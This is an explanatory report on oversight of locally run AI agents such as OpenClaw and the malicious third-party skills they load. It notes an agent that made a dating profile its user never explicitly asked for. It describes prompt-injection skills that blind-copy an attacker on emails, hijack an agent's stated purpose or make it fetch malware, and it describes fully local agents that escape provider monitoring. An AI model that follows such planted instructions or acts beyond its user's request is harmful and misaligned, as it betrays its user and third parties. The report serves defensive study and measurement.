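# Overseeing AI agents that run on users' own machines with third-party skills

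## Agents on a user's own machine and what the model provider can see

An AI agent is software that passes a task to a language model and carries out the steps the model returns, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Many agents run in the data centres of the company that offers them. A *locally run agent* runs on the user's computer, with access to the user's files and logged-in accounts. It can also gain new abilities through *skills*, small packages of written instructions (and sometimes code) that anyone can publish or install.

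Where an agent runs affects who can oversee it. A company that serves a model over the internet can log requests, run automatic classifiers on them and close the accounts of people who break its rules. These powers make up *provider monitoring*. A locally run agent does much of its work out of the provider's view, and if the model also runs on the user's computer, the provider sees nothing. Oversight then has to come from other controls. Marketplaces that host skills can check them before publication and remove bad ones later. Operating systems can limit what an agent reaches, and the online services it visits can set conditions. How far these controls make up for the lack of provider monitoring depends on how a locally run agent works.

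### OpenClaw and the path of one request

OpenClaw is the usual example of an agent that runs on a user's own machine. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay. It later had several other names, including Clawdbot, which became Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has been called OpenClaw since 30 January 2026. By early March the project had 247,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 at the end of August. The code carries the permissive MIT licence, which matters for oversight because anyone may copy the code, change it and run the changed copy without asking.

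A working installation has five parts. The *model* takes in text and produces text. The *agent program*, also called a harness, sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The core of OpenClaw's agent program is the Gateway, which the unofficial guide *Core Concepts* describes as a single long-running process that holds the conversations, chat connections and scheduled jobs. *Tools* are functions the agent program offers the model, such as reading a file or driving a web browser. *Skills* explain how to use the tools for a particular job. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that let the agent act as the user. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* starts with a typical setup of a paid key for Anthropic's models, a WhatsApp account to link to the agent, and a machine that stays on.

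Suppose the user sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to find last month's invoices, add them up and tell the accountant the total. Going by OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, events run in this order:

1. The Gateway takes in the message, matches it to a session (one continuing conversation) and queues it, so that two runs do not write to the same session at once.
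2. It assembles a prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, the list of available skills, background files from the workspace and the conversation so far.
3. It sends the prompt to the model. The reply may be plain text, or it may be a *tool call*, a structured request such as one to list the files in a folder.
4. If it is a tool call, the program checks that the arguments have the right form and then runs the tool on the computer. A plugin can step in just before this and block the call.
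5. The result goes back to the model, which may ask for another tool. Here it would probably ask for the invoices one at a time, and then for the tool that sends messages.
6. When the model produces a final answer, the program delivers it to WhatsApp and saves the transcript.

The model produces only text, which the agent program turns into actions on the computer, using whatever permissions the user has given it. A full record of those actions can therefore exist only on the machine where the agent program runs, while a record of the model's inputs and outputs can exist wherever the model runs. Most of what follows about monitoring depends on whether the agent program and the model run on the same machine.

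### What a skill contains and when the agent reads it

A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md, according to Agent Skills, the site of the open standard that Anthropic developed and released. The file has a header, with at least a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Because many agent programs follow the standard, one skill can work in all of them. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *MalSkillBench* that there are over 1.6 million skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and over 64,000 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace.

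An agent does not read all this at once. Loading happens in three stages, which the standard calls discovery, activation and execution.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that, at startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's messages. By the formula in OpenClaw's *Skills*, the list takes 195 characters, plus 97 for each skill, plus the length of each skill's name, description and file location. Twenty skills with 150 characters in those fields come to 195 + 20 × 247 = 5,135 characters, or about 1,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The list is short enough that a user can keep dozens of skills installed and forget about them. The model still receives text written by third parties in every session, including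 sessions that never use the skills.

A skill activates when a request matches its description, and the agent then reads the whole of SKILL.md into the model's context. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows their instructions instead of the user's. Skills are an awkward case because the model is supposed to follow their instructions, and there is no clear line between a skill that tells the agent how to do its job and one that also tells it to do something else.

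In the execution stage, the agent follows the instructions and runs any scripts they call for. It can run a script without first reading the code. The script then runs as an ordinary program on the user's computer, with as much access as the agent program allows. If the user has stored a secret for a skill, such as a key to a paid service, OpenClaw places it in the environment of the host process for the length of the run, not inside the *sandbox* (an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and system functions that a program can reach). OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

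Skill names pose a smaller risk. When two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the user's workspace instead of the one that came with the program. Skills installed from ClawHub normally go into that workspace, so a downloaded skill is used in place of a built-in one with the same name.

All this is quite different from using a tool that somebody else runs on a server. Agents reach such tools through ordinary web interfaces or through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for the purpose. Take a currency converter. If it runs on a remote server, the agent program sends an amount and two currencies and gets a number back. The server's operator sees those three items and nothing else on the user's machine. The operator can also keep a log, fix a fault for every user at once and cut off an abusive client. If the converter is a skill, the script sits on the same disk as the user's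 tax records. The user gains something by this, since they can inspect the script and stay on a version they trust, whereas a server operator can change a remote tool overnight. What they lose is the separation. Once the script is running, only the limits on the user's own machine stand between it and everything else there. (A remote tool isn't harmless either. Its answer goes to the model as text, and that text can carry a prompt injection.)

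### Three arrangements, and what each one exposes

The model and the agent program can each run at the provider or on the user's machine. Three of these combinations matter in practice. The third requires an *open-weight model*, a model whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

| Arrangement | What the provider can log | What it can classify or refuse | What suspending the account does |
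|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted: the provider runs both the model and the agent program | Model requests, tool calls and what happens on its own servers | Requests, replies and individual actions | Stops the agent |
| Local agent program, hosted model | Model requests, with whatever files and tool results the program puts in them | Requests and replies | Cuts off one model; the program, skills and files stay |
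| Local agent program, open-weight model on the user's hardware | Nothing | Nothing | There is no account |

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, and sorts deployments into four types by the traces they leave. It divides hosted agents, which don't run on a user's machine, into two types. In one, an organisation runs agents for itself in a governed cloud environment, and in the other, a software vendor builds them into a product. The paper's hybrid and fully local types correspond to the second and third rows of the table. Even with hosted agents, one company does not necessarily see everything. When an organisation builds its own agent on a rented model, the provider logs the model calls and the organisation logs the tool use. When a vendor sells the agent inside a product, the vendor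 holds the combined records and its customers get a filtered view.

People tend to get the second row wrong. An OpenClaw installation with an Anthropic key runs locally, but the provider can still monitor it. Each step of the loop sends the provider the conversation, the text of any skill the agent has activated and the results of earlier tool calls. If the agent reads a bank statement and passes it to the model, the provider receives it. A classifier could therefore catch a SKILL.md that tells the agent to gather passwords. The model could refuse, and the provider could close the account.

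The model provider can't see activity that never reaches the model as text. Guo and colleagues describe a malicious skill called math-calculator, whose script opens a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine. If an agent ran the script, the provider's log would contain a request to run a file named calculate.py and whatever the script printed, but not the attacker's commands, which would travel over the separate connection. Some actions bypass the model completely. For example, an OpenClaw skill can define a typed command that goes directly to a tool, so the provider has no model request to inspect. The provider also has to rely on the agent program to report what the tools returned, and if the program is open source, the machine's owner can change it to report anything.

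The user's machine holds records of the activity that the model provider can't see. Bollinger and colleagues note that the screenshots, keystrokes and files from a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stay on that machine. Recording software in the operating system's kernel can capture each file access and each new process, and it keeps working even if the agent tampers with its own log. Reading those records requires privileged access to the machine. A network observer outside the machine can see that it is contacting a model provider, but so many developers do this all day that the observer can't learn much from the volume of traffic alone.

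What the model provider can see also depends on contracts and settings, and some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. Suspension has limits too, because a provider that cancels a key removes only one entry from the list of models an agent can use. OpenClaw's *Local models* includes ready-made settings for such a list, with a hosted model first and a local one as the fallback, or the reverse.

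In a halfway case, the user rents time on an open-weight model from an independent data centre. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, recommends a European host that promises zero data retention. The model's developer sees none of the user's traffic. The host could look at it, but keeps no copy to examine later. For monitoring purposes, this arrangement belongs in the table's second row, although the host's selling point is that it does not monitor its users.

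In the third row, where the agent is fully local, Bollinger and colleagues find no billing relationship, no standard layer of governance, and no third party that can see what the agent does. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests remains, but the person who holds the weights can train it away or download a version that someone has already altered. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 8,608 collections of such altered models on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts, and the altered ones with 80%. The agent still leaves traces at the websites it visits, but an engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said these look just like the traces of a person at the same computer, since the agent uses the same browser and connection.

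### What open-weight models can do on hardware people own

How much the third row matters depends on how capable an agent with no provider is. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, and the gap has been fairly steady. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

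Other measurements show a wider gap. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* includes an October finding that the lag is six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private-test lag is probably a better guide to real work.

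These models, though, are too large to run on a home computer. Hegghammer, an academic who has experimented with local models for two years, estimates that hardware for the biggest would cost £30,000 to £40,000. OpenClaw's developers give a similar figure, about $30,000, for running an agent comfortably on a local model. They advised in May 2026 that a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could handle only lighter prompts, with longer waits. NVIDIA's guide *Install a local-first AI agent* is more encouraging, but NVIDIA has an interest in selling the cards. The guide pairs OpenClaw with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 24-gigabyte card, and with models of 9 or 12 billion parameters on cheaper cards.

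Reports from people who use such models for work fall somewhere between. Hegghammer runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on two second-hand graphics cards that cost him £1,500, and estimates that it can do perhaps 70% of the tasks he uses agents for. He can't always tell beforehand whether it can do a given task, so he avoids it when the stakes are high and time is short. He does use it to find broken links and formatting errors in an archive of 3,000 notes. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports that a workstation card paid for itself within two or three months at his small software company. He still does not trust the models on it without supervision. They get stuck in endless loops and make things up, especially after *quantisation*, which stores the parameters at lower precision so that a model fits into less memory.

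These are two men's experiences, and neither ran a controlled test. But they count against the bleaker view of a software engineer in *Signals in the Noise*, who in June 2026 called models on hardware under $5,000 "really not that smart". In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier, though it cautioned that small models are often tuned to particular benchmarks. The models keep changing, and none of the experience above covers Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local deployment and coding.

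Someone who stops using hosted models today can still run an agent, but it will be less reliable on hard tasks. A model running on a home computer can tidy files, fill in forms and send messages, which are also the things a malicious skill would make an agent do.

### Why people choose to run locally, and what it costs them

Most reasons for running the model locally have nothing to do with evading anyone. Hegghammer wanted to process sensitive material, including jihadi propaganda, which a provider's classifier might well flag regardless of who was reading it or why. People would also rather not send their tax records, diaries and medical letters to a company that stores them. OpenClaw's developers call local-only operation the strongest privacy path.

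The other attraction of running a model locally is independence. A model on the user's own disk works without an internet connection, and nobody can raise its price, retire it or lock the user out by mistake. It can also be cheaper if the machine is busy enough, as Ellis found. Hegghammer has since moved nearly all his work to rented open-weight models, because he thinks shared data centres give most people better privacy for their money than private hardware does.

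Running a model locally reduces safety as well as capability. Local models run without the provider's filters, and OpenClaw's developers warn that small or heavily quantised models raise the risk from prompt injection. A user who moves to a small local model for privacy therefore needs the remaining controls more than someone with a hosted model does.

### Willing users and unwilling operators

Oversight of these agents covers two separate problems, and a control that solves one may do nothing for the other.

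In one case, the user wants protection. They may have installed a skill that steals passwords, or the agent may have misread their request. In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made a profile for him on a dating site for agents and was screening matches. He had told it to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, but had not explicitly asked for a date. A *willing user* like this will accept a scanner, a sandbox or a warning if it isn't too much of a nuisance. The owner of the machine wants these controls to work, but they can still fail if an attacker gets round them or the user grows careless.

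The other problem is protecting people from an *unwilling operator*, who runs an agent to defraud or attack them and does not want anyone watching. This operator owns the machine and can edit the agent program, and so can disable any check that runs there. Bollinger and colleagues point out that someone could build a fully local agent specifically to avoid detection by regulators. A criminal group could afford the hardware, and the models are good enough to be useful to it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

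Provider monitoring is unusual in that it can catch both a poisoned skill on a willing user's machine and a fraudster, who has no more control over the provider's servers than anyone else. Running the model locally removes both protections. Replacements for the willing user can sit on the machine or in the marketplace, but those for the unwilling operator have to sit somewhere the operator does not control, such as the bank or website the agent is trying to use.

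The two can overlap. Once a malicious skill has taken over a willing user's agent, the skill's author is in effect its operator and may use it against third parties without the owner's knowledge. The person using a machine also does not always control it. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies and state-run companies from running OpenClaw on office computers. An employee there might be unwilling, but the employer's administrators hold the rights to the computer, so controls on the device can still bind the employee.

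## How malicious skills work and how common they are

A skill can do harm through the code in its scripts or the instructions in its text. Using code is the older method. Guo and colleagues compared math-calculator, the skill whose script gives an attacker control of the machine, with a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry of Python code. Both contained the same few lines, apart from the attacker's address. The package ran them during installation, while the skill runs them when someone asks the agent to do arithmetic.

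A malicious skill can work through written instructions alone, without a script. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose SKILL.md contains instructions to blind-copy an attacker on outgoing messages without asking or telling the user. The agent already has access to the mail account, so it can do this with its ordinary tools. A person reading the file would see that something was wrong, but an agent treats the instructions as part of the job unless its model refuses.

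Many malicious skills use both routes. Liu and colleagues found one that copies a legitimate skill for making presentations almost exactly, but adds three lines to the original 484. The new lines tell the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's files to the attacker. An instruction to back up a file looks harmless, and so might an upload script in a skill that really did make backups.

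Neither route requires an *exploit*, a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access nobody granted, so there is no bug for a software update to fix. Malware on a phone usually has to break out of the space that the operating system gives each app. A skill starts with the agent's own access, which in OpenClaw is often system-wide, and the security company Bitdefender warns that a malicious skill inherits all of it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that the skill can act through accounts the agent has already logged in to. The attacker doesn't need much expertise either, and Liu and colleagues put the difficulty closer to writing a scam email than to developing an exploit.

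### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed cases

Liu and colleagues made the most careful attempt to count malicious skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills in public GitHub repositories, and narrowed the set in three stages.

The researchers first searched every skill's text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or downloading a program and immediately running it. Fixed search terms miss manipulative wording, so they also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, 4.4% of the total.

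The team then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and the files it touched. They tried several inputs per skill and limited each run to 60 seconds. They found 762 cases that called for a closer look, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection to an address the documentation did not mention.

Finally, two of the researchers independently examined all 762 skills and counted a skill as malicious only if both were at least fairly confident. They confirmed 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with good reasons for behaving in ways that look suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The marketplaces later removed all 157, which gives the verdicts some outside support.

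The confirmed skills contained 632 separate problems, about four each. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in executable scripts. Only 209 of the 632 problems involved manipulating the agent through its instructions, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md were of some other kind. The most common type overall was a command to download and run outside code, which an attacker can write directly into the instructions.

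Of the 157 malicious skills, 85 (54.1%) came from one actor, who impersonated a different brand in each. Guo and colleagues, who examined the same data, list Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn among the brands. The 85 skills shared 26 identical lines, including "Your credentials, your choice", and told the agent to install a program from a server the attacker controlled.

Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills between two types of attacker. *Data Thieves* use external code to collect passwords and keys and send them elsewhere. *Agent Hijackers* override the agent's instructions to control what it does. One hijacking skill, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, was disguised as a safety tool, with rules described as impossible to bypass. Another, Slack Bridge, contained an instruction not to use the tool for asking the user questions.

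There were 110 skills of the Data Thief type and 16 of the Agent Hijacker type. Eight skills combined downloaded code with overridden instructions, when about 18 would be expected by chance, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate strategies. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because by their figures at least 75 of the 110 Data Thief skills came from the brand impersonator, and dozens of copies of one template show only one attacker's preference. The distinction still matters for defence, because a Data Thief skill has to contact a server, which a monitor can watch for, while an Agent Hijacker skill may leave no sign except its wording.

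### Why 0.16% is a floor

The 157 confirmed skills are 0.16% of the collection. A skill was confirmed only if it matched one of the patterns and then misbehaved within a minute in a monitored container. Liu and colleagues knew this would miss some malicious skills, so they had two researchers read a sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates.

Of the sample, 4.9% were classed as legitimate security tools. Another 1.9%, about eight skills, were real attacks that the test had missed because they stored something in one session and used it in a later one. The remaining 93.2% contained *dormant triggers*, conditions that never occurred during the test. A trigger might be a certain date, administrator rights, or a computer name that suggests the machine runs a company's live systems.

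If the missed attacks were equally common among all 4,130, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, raising the rate to 0.24%. If every dormant trigger also concealed an attack, the total would be about 4,100 skills, or 4.2%.

That higher figure should not be taken as an estimate. An appendix to the paper calls the dormant group malware, but nobody saw these skills do anything harmful, and plenty of legitimate software also waits for a condition before acting. The paper's two accounts of the unconfirmed skills are also hard to reconcile. If most of the 605 that set off an alarm were benign tools, those alone would make up at least 7.3% of the unconfirmed candidates, yet the reviewers judged only 4.9% of their sample to be benign. Chance may explain part of the gap. The reviewers may also have been more inclined to judge a skill malicious when they had no clean test result for it.

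Other omissions lowered the count of malicious skills. The team classed the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as likely benign and closely examined only a small sample of them. The collection also left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place.

### ClawHavoc

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. One of its researchers, Oren Yomtov, did the work with his own OpenClaw agent, which had been installing skills from the marketplace. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical methods. It treated those 335 as a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

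The skills had professional-looking documentation and names that people might search for, such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 supposed auto-updaters. Another 29 had names like clawhubb and cllawhub, to catch anyone who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own command-line program.

The harmful part was a "Prerequisites" section, which said that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program. On Windows, this was a password-protected ZIP file, which kept antivirus software from scanning the contents. On a Mac, the instructions were to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal. The encoded command fetched a second script, which fetched the malware.

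On Macs the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) notes that the campaign focused on people who run OpenClaw continuously, often on a Mac mini bought for the purpose.

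The six skills outside the campaign were more varied. Two searched a prediction market as advertised, but a command around line 180 of the code gave an attacker control of the user's machine whenever someone ran a search. One that claimed to report the weather sent OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address.

Attackers kept using this method after the first wave. In May 2026, Unit 42 found two skills for users of the charting service TradingView that ClawHub's checks had not caught. Both skills had the same fake prerequisite and the same type of encoded command as before, but a new server and a different password stealer.

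### What the wild samples have in common

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills published on ClawHub, recovering many from the marketplace's history after they had been removed. Two of the 50 accounts that published the skills supplied 569 of them, or 81%. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% included a fake prerequisite and 35% targeted cryptocurrency.

The team's sampling method probably exaggerates this concentration. They started from published reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, so an attacker who uploaded hundreds of skills was much more likely to be in the sample than one who uploaded a single skill. But studies that began with whole marketplaces also found a few prolific attackers. Liu and colleagues found the brand impersonator, and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* links a single account to 199 skills.

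Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself instead of using it to reach the computer. A skill called project-init added an instruction to the agent's settings that made every new session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others rewrote the agent's stated purpose to make it serve someone called "Mi$tA" and recruit other agents. Malicious code packages have no equivalent attack, because ordinary programs have no stated purpose to rewrite.

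Researchers disagree widely about how common prompt injection is in malicious skills, mostly because they define it differently. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, a study by the security company Snyk, found it in 91% of their confirmed cases, while Guo and colleagues call it nearly absent from theirs. Fake prerequisites are hard to classify. They resemble prompt injection because they are text that gets an agent to do something harmful, and Guo and colleagues use one to illustrate the technique. But they count most skills of this kind as malware delivery, because that is the result.

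### Why the published rates differ

Several teams measured the share of malicious skills in the first weeks of 2026, and their estimates range from well under 1% to 17%. A higher figure, 26.1%, often appears beside them. *SkillProbe* (2026) traces it to an earlier audit that Liu also led, which looked for any of 14 kinds of security weakness.

| Source | Skills examined | Rate | What the rate counts |
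|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | 0.16% | Harmful behaviour in a test, confirmed by two reviewers |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub, early February | 1.9% | Malicious skills confirmed by hand, with some flagged skills still unreviewed |
| *ClawdPwned*, a security audit | 2,556 OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | 1.9% | Skills judged likely to be malicious |
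| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, start of February | 11.9% | Malicious skills, including every copy from one campaign |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, number not given, first week of February | About 17% | Skills showing malicious behaviour |
| Earlier audit, cited in *SkillProbe* | 31,132 on skills.rest and SkillsMP | 26.1% | At least one weakness, deliberate or accidental |

The widest gap between the rates comes from differences in definition. The first and last rows cover the same two sites, but one rate is about 160 times the other. The 26% figure counts skills with weaknesses, such as careless password handling, even if their authors meant no harm. It helps estimate how many skills an attacker could abuse, but it doesn't measure how many attackers there are.

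Differences in checking probably explain most of the gap between Snyk's 2% and Koi's 12%, since both teams examined ClawHub at about the same time. Snyk's scanner flagged 10.9% of skills for suspicious downloads, the hallmark of ClawHavoc, and 13.4% for at least one critical problem. Snyk's researchers then confirmed 76 cases by hand and said they had no time to review the rest. Koi recognised the ClawHavoc template, so it could count every copy. The 49 cases in *ClawdPwned* are harder to reconcile with Koi's 341, unless *ClawdPwned* used a snapshot from before most of the ClawHavoc uploads. Bitdefender gives no sample size for its 17%, so readers cannot tell exactly why it is higher than Koi's figure.

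The share of malicious skills a study finds also depends on which marketplaces it covers. SkillsMP and skills.rest collect skills from public GitHub projects, including many that developers wrote for their own work. ClawHub serves OpenClaw users, whose agents tend to have wide access and sometimes a cryptocurrency wallet. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) supports this explanation. Its search of 134,934 skills on three marketplaces, including Lobehub and Skills.sh, found 131 that reviewers agreed were malicious. That is about 0.1%, close to the result from Liu and colleagues.

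The share of skills that are malicious depends on when it was measured. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than twice as many as two weeks earlier, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the rate had fallen to under 8%. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 listings in March and 65,175 in June. A rate from the first week of February describes a small marketplace in the middle of an attack and is not a sound estimate for the current one.

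All these rates also depend on how many copies a few attackers uploaded. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's rate falls from 11.9% to 0.24%. Without the brand impersonator's skills, the rate from Liu and colleagues falls from 0.16% to 0.07%. The copies were real and could infect anyone who installed them, so they belong in a count of dangers. But a high rate may reflect one attacker's many uploads, and removing them could lower it quickly.

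The rates in the table also don't give a user's chance of installing something malicious, since people don't pick skills at random. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, though they warn that attackers can inflate download counts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) leaves out both the most popular skills and those that nobody installs, in an attempt to reflect ordinary use more closely. In its sample of 6,309 skills, publishers on SkillsMP contributed an average of 4.1 skills each, compared with 1.7 on ClawHub, so one careless or dishonest publisher can count several times.

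Some alarming numbers come directly from the marketplaces' automatic scanners. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, report that ClawHub's scanners labelled 46.8% of skills suspicious, while SkillsDirectory's labelled only 6%. They also took 2,887 cases from other sites, all flagged by two scanning tools, and examined each skill's GitHub project. Only 15 still looked suspicious. For instance, a skill that deletes files is less worrying if it belongs to a well-documented project for managing disk space.

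This is good evidence that a scanner's flag falls far short of proving that a skill is malicious. It does not show that malicious skills are rare on ClawHub, which Holzbauer and colleagues had to exclude because its skills have no GitHub project to examine. They also concede that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. On the evidence as a whole, confirmed malicious skills made up a fraction of 1% of the large GitHub-based indexes in early 2026, and probably about a tenth of ClawHub during its worst week.

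### Harm without malware

In June 2026 Unit 42 reported two ClawHub skills that are harder to classify as malicious than the password stealer in ClawHavoc, because neither contained any conventional malware.

The first, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever a user asked a financial question, the agent first had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. Each entry had a referral link, which identifies whoever sent the customer, and the instructions required the agent to always use it, so the advice amounted to advertising. The list was *runtime-fetched content*, material that a skill downloads each time it runs, so the publisher could start promoting a different bank without changing the skill.

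The other skill, letssendit, recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Its instructions led each agent to send SOL, a cryptocurrency, to a wallet the operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token, SENDIT, at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, and then launch it to the public. Outsiders might mistake the agents' activity for real demand and push the price up, and the operator could then sell. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but gives no figure for how many agents joined or how much anyone lost.

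Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious if it shows at least one of six kinds of behaviour and its author evidently intended the abuse. The six include stealing credentials, running remote code, and having functions that nobody could infer from the description. Money-radar stole no credentials, and its SKILL.md said openly that the links carried referral tracking. On the other hand, most users read the agent's answer and not the file behind it, and nothing in the answer would have told them that someone was earning a commission. Many ordinary comparison websites live on commissions too. If the agent had disclosed the arrangement with each recommendation, it would be hard to call the skill malicious, even though its code and its product list would be exactly the same. (Unit 42 also notes that the server's domain had appeared in earlier campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful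 commands. That is a reason to distrust the publisher, whatever one thinks of referral links.)

Disclosure would not be enough with letssendit, because someone might install the skill knowing what it does and hoping to profit, while the losses would fall on strangers who bought the token later. A definition focused on protecting the person who installs a skill does not cover this. Guo and colleagues list 15 kinds of malicious behaviour, and money-radar fits one of them, inserting biased content into an agent's answers. None of the 15 clearly describes agents pooling money to mislead a market. *ClawdPwned* does include one case with outside victims among its 49, a skill that used several Reddit accounts to manipulate votes while avoiding detection.

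Expert reviewers often can't agree either. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious and 27 as false alarms. Another 80 were attack tools of the kind security professionals use, which could be malicious or not depending on who ran them. The reviewers could not agree on the other 121, a third of the total.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares the skills in this middle ground to "potentially unwanted applications", the antivirus industry's term for programs that many people would object to but that are not plainly malware, such as bundled advertising software. It argues that the same capability can be acceptable or not depending on who wrote the skill, what they disclosed and how much authority the agent has. Xiong and Zhang found signs of some privileged capability, such as running commands or using credentials,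 in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read, so a rule that flagged every skill with a dangerous capability would flag most of the marketplace.

OpenClaw deleted both skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. A marketplace can settle individual cases like these by having a person review the publisher's record and consider who could be harmed. An automatic check needs a rule in advance. For money-radar, that rule would have to depend on whether users knew about the commissions, which a program can't determine from the skill's files.

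## Signing, and what compromised package registries show about it

A marketplace can review a publisher's record only if it knows who the publisher is, and users need to know that the files they downloaded are the ones the publisher released. *Signing* meets both needs by attaching cryptographic proof that a given key or identity approved exactly these files. Few skills are signed yet, but npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and PyPI, its Python counterpart, have used signatures for several years. A run of attacks in 2025 and 2026 tested how much they help.

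### Making and checking a signature

The process has five steps:

1. The publisher *hashes* the files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and the slightest change to the file gives a completely different string. With the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.
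2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which stays secret. The signature is s = Sign(private key, H(files)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(files), s), which succeeds only if the matching private key made the signature and the files have not changed since.
3. A third party binds the key to an identity. A public key is only a long number, so a certificate authority issues a certificate that links it to a company, say, or to an account on GitHub.
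4. The signing software records the signature in a *transparency log*, a public list that nobody can quietly edit. If a thief signs something in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the entry.
5. The installer verifies the result. It hashes the files it received, checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the name on the certificate with the name it expected.

That comparison of names is easy to leave out, but without it the rest of the verification offers little protection, because a stranger can put a valid signature on a malicious skill.

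Private keys that last for years attract thieves, as Red Hat warns in *Who really built that?* Registries address this with *keyless* signing, which Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, a study of package provenance. The publisher, or the publisher's build service, proves its identity to a signing service called Sigstore, which then issues a short-lived certificate for a key that nobody has to store.

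NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies signing to skills. One signature file, skill.oms.sig, covers every other file and subfolder in the skill, so it protects the instructions as well as the scripts. If someone adds a file later, strict verification fails. To check a skill, the user needs NVIDIA's root certificate, which the company keeps in its public skills repository. Anyone who took over that repository could replace the certificate along with the skills, so a copy of the certificate saved earlier is safer. NVIDIA tells publishers to scan and review a skill before they sign it, because "signing does not prove a skill is safe".

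### Attestations, short-lived credentials and pinning

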